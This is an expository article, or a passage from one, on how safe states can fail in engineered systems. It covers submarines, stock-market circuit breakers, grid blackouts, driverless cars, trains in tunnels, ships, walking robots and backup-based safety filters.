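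The case against flooding depends heavily on a chart that outsiders cannot check, because the Navy has not released it. Rule, who used that chart, said in 2021 that the one the Navy did release was different. The court reported before searchers had found and photographed the wreck, and it could not tell whether the pumps had stopped at 9:11 or only slowed down. In the sequence it considered most likely, the engines kept running until at least 9:12 and a half. Davis believes that nobody will ever know exactly what happened on board.

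The dispute mainly affects the first event in the sequence, not the later ones. Both sides agree that the reactor shut down, the engines stopped and the ballast system failed. The court concluded that if the engines had run much longer, the submarine could have surfaced despite any kind of pipe burst except one, which the Navy has kept classified. The court assumed a working reactor, so its conclusion supports the view that propulsion was important but does not prove that leftover steam would have been enough.

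Bryant's team mainly blames people's failure to appreciate how dangerous the new diving depth was. The ballast system was inadequate at that depth, and in a drill before the voyage the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. The shutdown rule was part of the same problem because it did not change with depth. Losing the engines for ten minutes was a nuisance near the surface but could be fatal at 1,300 feet.

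### Which conditions held?

| Case | Known in advance? | Reachable? | Lasting until help arrives? | Safe for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scram with working cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes, while cooling continues | Yes |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Yes | Yes | No | No, once the fuel overheated |
| Chernobyl | Yes | No | Never reached | No |
| USS Thresher | Only for shallow water | Yes, for the reactor | Yes, for the reactor | No |

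The operators at Chernobyl were right to aim for a shutdown state, but the reactor could not reach it safely. It would have been shut down with all its rods inserted, but inserting them first caused a surge in power. Other reactors of the same type had scrammed without harm, so whether a scram was safe depended on where the rods were when it began.

Whether shutting down the Thresher's reactor was safe depends on whether the system is the reactor alone or the whole submarine. The reactor's protection equipment responded to conditions in the reactor and not to depth, so it worked the same way at 1,300 feet as near the surface. The reactor itself fared well. Martin reports that the Navy was still checking the wreck site in 1993 and had found radiation no higher than normal.

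## Does a trading halt or a generator trip protect the whole system?

The Thresher's protection equipment kept the reactor safe but left the submarine without its engines. Protecting one part can also harm the whole in stock markets and power grids, which have thousands of parts, many with their own owners and protection. Suspending trading in a share or disconnecting a generator may protect that share or generator, but the effect on the market or grid depends on how many others are suspended or disconnected at the same time.

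### How US trading halts work

US exchanges use two kinds of automatic halt, commonly called circuit breakers. The market-wide kind depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20% halt applies.

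A single-stock halt depends on how far a share's price moves from its average over the previous five minutes. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below that average, and the limit for smaller companies is usually 10%. If a large company's shares average $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75 and nobody accepts or withdraws that offer within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the shares for five minutes.

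These pauses are routine. The exchanges' LULD Operating Committee counted 10,763 of them in 2025, or about 43 per trading day (*Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). Prices reached a limit 97,195 times, so about one in nine of those led to a pause.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

A short halt appears to have worked very well during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. One fund manager was using a program to sell E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. The program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and buyers were disappearing. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic protection paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise,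 even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in that explanation, and a single episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without the pause. Five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything, so many of the returning buyers were probably programs.

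The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, and a second shortage of buyers developed in them at about 2:45. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that many trading firms have their own automatic pauses. Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a firm, because it cannot make new losses at prices it no longer trusts if it isn't trading. But so many firms stopped together that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No market-wide halt was triggered, because the index had not fallen far enough.

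### The halts of August 2015

Regulators introduced the single-stock limits in response to the flash crash. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Asian markets, the limits stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

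That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had not started trading or were halted. Traders could not work out what the funds were worth or protect themselves by selling the underlying shares, so many withdrew. One large fund that follows the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only about 5%. The funds then hit their own limits and stopped trading too, which removed more of the prices that traders relied on.

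### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's exchanges first traded under a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and the main index reached both of the breaker's limits that day. On 7 January, the index reached the first limit about 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but within about two minutes the index reached the second limit and the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule from the next morning.

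The United States had already tried limits this close together. On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index reached the second limit of 550 points in less than half an hour. Regulators widened the limits the following year because they worried that early halts might set off panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

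| Rule | First halt | Second halt | Closed for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1997 | About 4.5%, 30 minutes | About 7%, 1 hour | No separate limit |
| US, from 1998 | 10%, 1 hour | 20%, 2 hours | 30% |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| US, now | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |

The first two limits in the present US rule are six percentage points apart. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the index did not go on to fall 13%, the second limit, on any of those days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

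### The magnet effect

China's regulator partly blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so help cause it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled the basic logic in 1994. People who may be unable to trade later will trade sooner, which can move the price towards the limit.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen without panic. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about a company's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can always repay because they can sell some shares each time the price falls.

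Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. After a 7% fall, the shares are worth $186. If the market closes and the shares reopen 50% lower, they are worth $93, which no longer covers the loan. The model sets no limit on how far prices can fall during a closure, so no loan is safe, and the optimists have to sell shares to repay everything before the halt begins. They can sell only to the pessimists, who pay only what they think the shares are worth. This forced sale becomes more likely as the price approaches the level that triggers the halt, so each piece of bad news moves the price more. The added volatility makes the halt more likely.

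The researchers found supporting evidence in US market data. In their model, circuit breakers are not always harmful, because halts can also prevent trades based on mistaken beliefs.

Studies of other markets disagree. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, which forced sales cannot explain, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit led to a five-minute auction. Traders there lost very little by being caught in a halt, so they had little reason to hurry.

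The magnet effect is hard to measure because a price near its limit has usually moved there in response to news, and more news may be arriving, which alone can make the price move faster. The US figures for 2025 suggest that reaching a single-stock limit does not usually lead to a pause, but they do not show how traders behaved as prices approached the limit, when the magnet effect would operate. The theory and the Spanish results suggest that the effect is weaker when halts are short and trading resumes in an orderly way.

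### What a halt leaves in place

A trading halt leaves everyone's positions unchanged. Investors still own their shares and owe their debts, and news continues to change what the shares are worth. Someone who has hedged a holding with a contract on another market may be unable to trade one while the other keeps trading. Brokers and clearing houses can still demand margin, the money that traders deposit to cover possible losses.

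On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne. Several firms, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, had large contracts that lost money as the price rose. The LME stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It estimated that the firms that guarantee trades would otherwise have had to find almost $20 billion in margin that day, and feared that several would default. Nickel trading did not resume until 16 March.

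The cancellation protected the traders who were losing money at the expense of those who had sold at the high prices. Some traders had already made other deals that depended on the cancelled ones, so the cancellation was unlike undoing a database transaction before anyone relies on it. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for about $470 million, and the English courts ruled for the LME.

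Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025. The regulator found that junior staff on duty overnight had widened the exchange's price limits and then switched them off, which made the price rise faster. Without this small automatic protection, the LME had to take a far more drastic step a few hours later. The exchange has since introduced daily price limits.

### The Iberian blackout

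A generator disconnects when the voltage is too high, because high voltage can damage its equipment. Disconnection is usually a safe state for the generator, but it can raise the voltage for those still connected.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. On 28 April 2025 many generators in Spain were absorbing it, and each one that disconnected stopped helping to lower the voltage.

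Power flows across the grid began to oscillate twice in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European association of grid operators, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
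| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
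| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

More than 50 million people lost power, some of them for up to 16 hours.

The 49-member expert panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its main transmission grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left little or no margin between permitted operation and mass disconnection. Some generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Operators also had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

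The grid's last automatic defence worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when generation falls short, which helps if the only problem is a lack of power. But in this case the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further, because lightly loaded lines run at higher voltages.

The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed the blackout on power stations that had not controlled voltage as the rules required, and denied that the grid had lacked inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government found several causes, including miscalculations by the operator. The panel did not assign legal liability. In its simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest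 of Europe, which supports Red Eléctrica on that point.

### Data centres that leave together

Customers can cause a similar problem by disconnecting. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Equipment at each end of the line cut the power and then tried three times to restore it, in case the fault had cleared. This produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

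Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid within moments. But some also count the dips, and typically after three in one minute they switch to their backup supply and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid together, out of about 1,500 MW lost in total. Data Center Dynamics reported that 60 data centres disconnected.

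The line protection had worked correctly, and the data centres had protected their computers. Together they caused a problem because the data centres' equipment counted each attempt to restore the line as another disturbance. The grid withstood it this time, with frequency rising from 60 to 60.047 Hz and operators bringing the voltage back down.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line in the same region failed and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary figures from PJM (the regional grid operator) and the utility Dominion. Losing the first 2,970 MW raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch to backup about a minute later, as in the Spanish cascade but on a smaller scale. (The two figures add up to more than the total because they are approximate.) PJM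 restored the balance within nine minutes.

### How safe parts make an unsafe whole

The owners of these data centres were acting sensibly given the costs they counted. In the threshold formula C / (C + L), C is the cost to a data centre of running on backup power for a while, and L is the cost of damaged or interrupted computers. C is much smaller than L, so even a slight chance of real danger justifies leaving the grid. The owners did not count the harm to the grid, and including it would raise C and therefore the threshold.

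That harm also depends on what the neighbours do. Suppose each generator that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.1 kV, and 100 generators have trip settings spread evenly over a range of 20 kV. Each kilovolt then contains five settings, so one trip causes, on average, half of another. Call this number r. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, one initial trip results in two trips in total. If the same 100 settings lie within 8 kV, r is 1.25, and the cascade grows until no generators are left. Real generators differ in size and location, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how identical equipment can be harmless on one grid and dangerous on another. The flash crash followed a similar pattern, as each firm that withdrew made prices less reliable for the rest. Robotaxis can likewise block a street if a whole fleet stops at once.

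Each part's safe state is known and easy to reach. But when too many parts enter their safe states together, those states fail the fourth condition, safety for others. They may then also not last, since a data centre on diesel generators eventually needs more fuel or a working grid.

### Keeping the parts from acting together

Staggered thresholds lower r by spreading out the trips. A wider gap between normal operation and the first threshold also helps, because small disturbances do not reach the threshold. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended that Spain keep its main grid within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would leave a margin of at least 15 kV before correctly set generators may disconnect. It also recommended automatic switching of the equipment that absorbs reactive power.

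Ride-through rules require equipment to stay connected during disturbances up to a set size and duration, so owners must accept slightly more risk to their equipment to protect the grid. The change might be modest for many data centres, since their batteries can already bridge a 66-millisecond dip, and the counting rule was the main reason they stayed off the grid for hours in 2024. They also need to reconnect gradually, because NERC warns that a large load returning all at once can disturb the grid again.

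Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. The rules for data centres are still being written. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's first standards would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. According to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November. NERC's first phase does not set minimum ride-through requirements; PJM expects those in 2027. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas already has a standard and that the first sites built to it are about to open. Cooper, who runs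 the energy company ON.energy, argues that firm rules need not slow construction.

A grid has to keep running, so its operators want as few parts as possible to disconnect at once. Stock markets need almost the opposite remedy, because they can stop for 15 minutes and the trouble in 2010 and 2015 came from some parts stopping while others continued. Market-wide halts therefore apply to every US stock exchange and to the related futures. Since the 2015 episode, when trading in a share is paused, other exchanges have also had to wait for its main exchange to reopen it before they resume trading it.

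Long halts are harder to justify as an automatic response, because they trap people in their positions for longer. US exchanges expect to introduce price limits for overnight trading on 6 December 2026, under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Nobody will be able to trade a share at more than 20% above or below its recent prices, but reaching the limit will not pause trading. A share's main exchange can still decide to halt it, and that halt will last for the rest of the night.

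## When is a stopped car, train, ship or robot in danger?

Braking removes most of what makes a moving vehicle dangerous. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 100 to 50 km/h loses three quarters of it. Once the car has stopped with its parking brake on, it can usually stand for hours without power, a driver or a working computer. Automatic emergency braking relies on this, but if it activates by mistake on a busy road, it can cause a rear-end crash.

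Once a vehicle has stopped, the remaining danger comes mostly from its surroundings, such as approaching traffic, smoke or rocks. This danger depends on where the vehicle stopped, and further braking can't reduce it.

### Where should a driverless car stop?

Standards for automated driving call the end state a minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or an automated system brings about to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The car may have broken down or left the conditions it was designed for. In an example from California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), police direct a working driverless lorry onto a detour outside its design limits, and it may have to stop.

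"Minimal risk" means the lowest risk among the options left, which can still be high. ISO (2024) distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the shoulder, and sets test procedures for the first two. Better stopping places are harder to reach, because the car has to keep sensing its surroundings, planning and steering until it gets there. For example, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recommends that a car stop in its path if its backup power fails after the main supply, because it might otherwise coast into something.

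SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, expects a level 4 system to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a level 3 system may need a human driver to do it. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that if this condition is defined as whatever the system can manage, every system that stops at all achieves it, and level 3 no longer exists as a separate level. The proposed remedy is to distinguish the condition the system can attain from the one it is expected to attain. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be all the system can attain, but it is still expected to reach the shoulder, so it has failed.

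This proposal would set a minimum that a poor design could not lower. But engineers would have to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins, and it is unclear which side a brake actuator belongs on.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted regulations on automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as UN News (2026) reports. The rules specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

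Regulators may also hear little about cars that stop in bad places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, noted that the draft required no report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the text did not define, or when conflicts arose on the way there.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

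According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a side impact is often sensible because it clears the lane. Engineers from Exponent, a firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that one camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

The car had arguably reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped. It then left that state for one that is normally better. Cruise had good reason to want its cars out of the way, because the city's fire department had complained that stalled robotaxis were obstructing its crews. But the right state depended on whether somebody was under the car, and the collision software did not establish that. The first of the four conditions, that the safe state is known in advance, therefore did not hold.

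Judging by the threshold formula, the software should have kept the car where it was. Blocking a city street for ten minutes does far less harm than dragging a person along it, so even a slight chance that someone is underneath is enough reason to stay put. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have occurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. But staying put can't be the rule for every collision, because other traffic may hit a car that stops on a motorway.

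### Robotaxis that waited for help

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs the city's largest robotaxi service, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but had sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stood waiting in already jammed streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

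A small overload is enough to turn brief stops into long ones. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. The queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait seven and a half minutes. On an ordinary day the same staff might answer within seconds. It was reasonable for each car to stop and request help, as it was for each data centre to disconnect from the grid, but in both cases the trouble came from many doing so at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively, which would reduce the number of requests.

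Robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, as crowds left a fireworks display. Waymo cars stuck in the gridlock apparently ran down their batteries and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), which is based on news reports and social media. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to get through the jam and clear the cars.

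A robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning use power even while it stands still. If the battery runs flat, the car stays stopped, so in a narrow sense it is still in its safe state, but it can no longer get out of anyone's way. The traffic it blocks can also delay the people coming to move it.

### Why a burning train should leave the tunnel

Railways have better reason than road traffic to treat stopping as safe. Signals normally admit only one train at a time to each section of track. A stopped train keeps the signal behind it at red, so the next train does not run into it. Trains also cannot leave the track, so they do not need to find a place to pull over. For more than a century, railway engineers have therefore made trains stop when a driver collapses, a coupling breaks or a passenger pulls the emergency handle.

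Stopping is usually safe for a train, but not when it is on fire in a tunnel. Early on 6 November 1972, the dining car of a Japanese night express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long. The crew stopped at once, as the rules required, and tried to uncouple the burning car. The overhead power supply then failed, so the train could not move. Thirty people died and more than 700 were injured, mostly from smoke.

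Three years earlier, another crew had found a fire on a train in the same tunnel. They drove the train out into the open, where firefighters could reach it, and nobody died. The railway disciplined them for breaking the rule. After the 1972 fire, it ran experiments with burning carriages and changed the rule, so that crews now keep going until they are out of the tunnel.

A passenger who pulls the emergency handle may not know that the train is in a tunnel, or that stopping there can be dangerous. European Union rules for passenger trains therefore give the driver the final decision. If the alarm goes off while the train is at a platform or just leaving one, the train brakes immediately, because someone may be caught in a door. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the brakes come on automatically, and can override the automatic braking at any time.

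An override is useful only if the train can still run. The same rules require trains approved for tunnels of any length to keep their traction and brakes working for 15 minutes at 80 km/h with a fire on board, which makes them fail-operational for that time. A train can cover 20 km in those 15 minutes, the greatest distance that the rules for new long tunnels allow between places where a burning train can stop and people can get out.

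Following one safety rule can still mean breaking another. In November 1996 a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train in the Channel Tunnel. The plan for such a fire was to drive on to the far end of the tunnel. But a warning light suggested that part of a wagon had dropped and might derail the train, so the driver stopped in the tunnel. All 34 people on board escaped through the service tunnel.

### Viking Sky

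A ship that loses engine power in open water may drift for days without harm. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, says that a loss of propulsion away from congested waters rarely becomes life-threatening. But near a coast in a storm, drifting can wreck the ship within an hour.

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky was carrying 1,374 people across Hustadvika, an exposed and notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm that forecasters had predicted. One of the four diesel engines that generated electricity for its propellers was out of service. Each engine had protection equipment that reduced its load if the lubricating oil pressure fell and shut it down if the pressure became critically low. The shutdown had a four-second delay so that brief, harmless dips would not trigger it.

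All three working engines had too little oil in their tanks, and the crew had no instructions on how much they should hold. As the ship rolled, the suction pipes drew in air and the oil pressure fell. The times below come from the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:37 | Low oil pressure makes one engine shift load to the other two |
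| 13:45 | Two of the three engines shut down |
| 13:56 | The crew restart one of them |
| 13:58 | Both running engines shut down, and the ship loses propulsion and steering |
| 14:00 | The captain sends a mayday, then has both anchors dropped, but they do not hold |
| 14:12 | Engineers start refilling the oil tanks |
| 14:22 | The first engine supplies power again |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors are working, with the ship about its own length from grounding |
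| 15:03 | The first helicopter arrives |
| 17:05 | The first tug arrives |

The ship was drifting at about 4 knots, fast enough to cover its own length of 228 metres in less than two minutes. The investigators concluded that it would have run aground before any helicopter or tug arrived. Although helicopters were based only 40 km away, rescuers lifted off just 460 people in 18 hours.

Other automatic equipment made matters worse. When the first two engines stopped, the ship slowed to below 6 knots, which made its stabilisers retract automatically. It then rolled more, which tends to expose the suction pipes further. After the blackout, about 1,000 alarms sounded in ten seconds, and nothing marked the important ones. The automatic recovery system relied on a standby engine, which the ship did not have that day, and the crew had never practised recovering without one.

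### If the engines had kept running

One argument is that the equipment should have kept the engines running to save the ship, even if this ruined them. Three engines are worth far less than 1,374 lives, and a few more minutes of power might have mattered. Ten minutes at 6 knots away from the land, for example, would have given the crew about 15 more minutes of drifting time. The pressure may also have recovered between rolls, since the first low-pressure alarm cleared in less than a minute.

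But an engine does not run for long without oil. Its bearings start to rub metal on metal, and they can seize or break up. The manufacturer, MAN, told the investigators that even a short intake of air could lead to severe engine damage. All three engines were short of oil, so they might well have failed close together. A breakdown can also start a fire in the engine room. The ship was saved because the crew could refill the tanks and restart the engines. If the engines had run until they broke, the ship might have had a little more time but then no way to recover.

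The shutdown looks defensible once the oil pressure had gone, though nobody can be certain because it isn't known how many more minutes the engines would have lasted. There were better opportunities to prevent the accident earlier. Low-oil-level alarms had sounded that morning and on the night of departure, but the engineers had stopped trusting them because the tank sensors were unreliable, and nobody added oil. Simulations indicate that the blackout would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the manufacturer's highest recommended level. With the earlier, slower safeguards out of use, the only protection left was an automatic shutdown that could do nothing except stop the engines.

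The investigators also found that the tanks' design broke international rules. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates the country's ships, rejects that finding but agrees that too little oil caused the shutdown.

An engine shutdown is harder to defend when the alarm is false. The Nautical Institute's *Automatic shutdown of main engine* describes a ship whose engine stopped while a pilot was on board, because a detector wrongly sensed oil mist, which can explode. The system shut down the engine one second after detection, too soon for anyone to intervene. The ship struck several channel markers before the crew could restart the engine.

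US rules try to limit such cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *46 C.F.R. §§ 62.25-15* (2024), designers may not install an automatic trip that would shut down a ship's propulsion if a control that limits the machinery would be a safe alternative. The rules for remote propulsion controls, published in eCFR, go further by defining "failsafe" to mean that the ship must keep its existing speed and direction of thrust after a control system failure until somebody takes over by hand. In a narrow channel, carrying on for a few minutes may be safer than stopping, unless the channel bends ahead.

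The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code for cargo ships that governments can apply from July 2026, calls for predefined "fallback states". A ship must be able to enter a fallback state, stay in it safely and eventually recover. The response must also avoid harm to other ships, infrastructure and the sea. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

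These provisions come closer to the four conditions than the UN guidance for cars does. They also rule out some easy answers. Anchoring, for instance, is not always a suitable fallback state, because the industry's own requirements state that anchoring equipment is not designed to hold a ship off an exposed coast in rough weather or to stop one that is drifting.

### Robots that fall when they stop

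A two-legged walking robot is in danger of falling even on an empty, level floor. Its motors keep it upright by correcting its balance many times a second, so its legs give way if someone cuts the power. A factory robot arm stays up without power because it has a heavy base and often has brakes on its joints.

Braking removes a walking robot's kinetic energy but not the much larger amount of energy that a fall would release. A 70 kg robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 80 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres higher when it stands than when it lies on the floor, a fall releases about 550 joules, roughly seven times as much.

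Locking a walking robot's joints in mid-stride would not keep it from falling over. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, is also often the wrong emergency stop for a walking robot. A category 1 stop is more promising because the robot sits or kneels under power before it switches off. Boston Dynamics offers both for its four-legged robot Spot. One command cuts power to the motors immediately, and another lets the robot settle on the ground first.

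A robot takes a second or more to sit down, and its sensors, computer and motors all have to work during that time, though any of them may be what has failed. A robot on a staircase, or one carrying a heavy box, may also have nowhere to sit. Like the designer of a driverless car, the robot's designer has to choose between a crude stop that needs almost none of the system to work and a better one that needs most of it.

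Older safety standards for industrial mobile robots largely assume a machine that stays upright without power. Since 2025, an ISO working group has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they move on legs or wheels. Participants include engineers from Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit. In a 2025 report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE called for agreed ways to measure and test stability. Without them, a manufacturer cannot easily show that a robot will stay up after a push or a failure, or predict how it will fall.

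In the meantime, designers have several partial solutions. They can duplicate the equipment that controls balance, as aircraft designers do for flight controls, so that the robot still has time to sit down after one failure. They can make the robot lighter, or add springs and dampers so that it sinks slowly when the power goes. They can also put the upper body on a wide wheeled base, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

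The simplest measure is to keep people out of reach. A toppling robot can hit anything within a distance of about its own height, or farther if its arms are stretched out. Early commercial robots such as Digit worked in areas closed to people, and Boston Dynamics tells users to keep off the stairs below Spot. If people stay far enough away, a fall damages only the robot and whatever it is carrying, although the robot still has no safe state. Keeping people away also rules out much of the work companies are developing humanoid robots to do, such as helping people at home.

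## How can a system show that a safe state is still within reach?

A walking robot needs working motors to sit down, and a driverless car needs sensors and steering to reach the hard shoulder. If they wait until something has gone wrong to check whether they can still do this, it may be too late. Control engineers therefore have a computer predict, before each action, whether the system could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it couldn't, the computer blocks or changes the action.

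### Allowed states and recoverable states

The state of a system, x, is the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For a car driving towards a wall, these are its speed and its distance from the wall. The allowed set, A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For the car, these are all the states in which it has not hit the wall.

A system can be in an allowed state and still have no way to avoid an unsafe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken any rule, but no brakes could stop it before it hits the wall.

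Engineers therefore look for a controlled invariant set, a region where some controller can keep the system forever using only the braking, steering or thrust it has. The largest such region inside A contains every state from which an accident is still avoidable. Computing it is practical only for fairly simple systems, because the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables.

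For more complex systems, engineers settle for a smaller region that a computer can check. They choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a terminal set, S, in which the manoeuvre can hold the system indefinitely. For the car, S contains the states in which it is standing still, clear of the wall. The recoverable set, R, contains every state from which the backup manoeuvre brings the system into S within a time T, without leaving A on the way:

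R = { x : x_b(t) is in A for all t from 0 to T, and x_b(T) is in S }

Here x_b(t) is the state after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from x.

The central theorem is that R is controlled invariant, provided that the backup manoeuvre keeps the system in S once it is there. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, credit it to a 2018 paper by Gurriet and others. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a version for systems that move in steps, as follows. Suppose the backup manoeuvre takes the system from a state x₀ in R through x₁, x₂ and so on to x_N, which is in S. The path from x₁ to x_N is one step shorter than the definition requires. One more step at the end restores the length, and that step is safe because the manoeuvre keeps the system in S. So x₁ is also in R, and the same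 argument applies to x₂.

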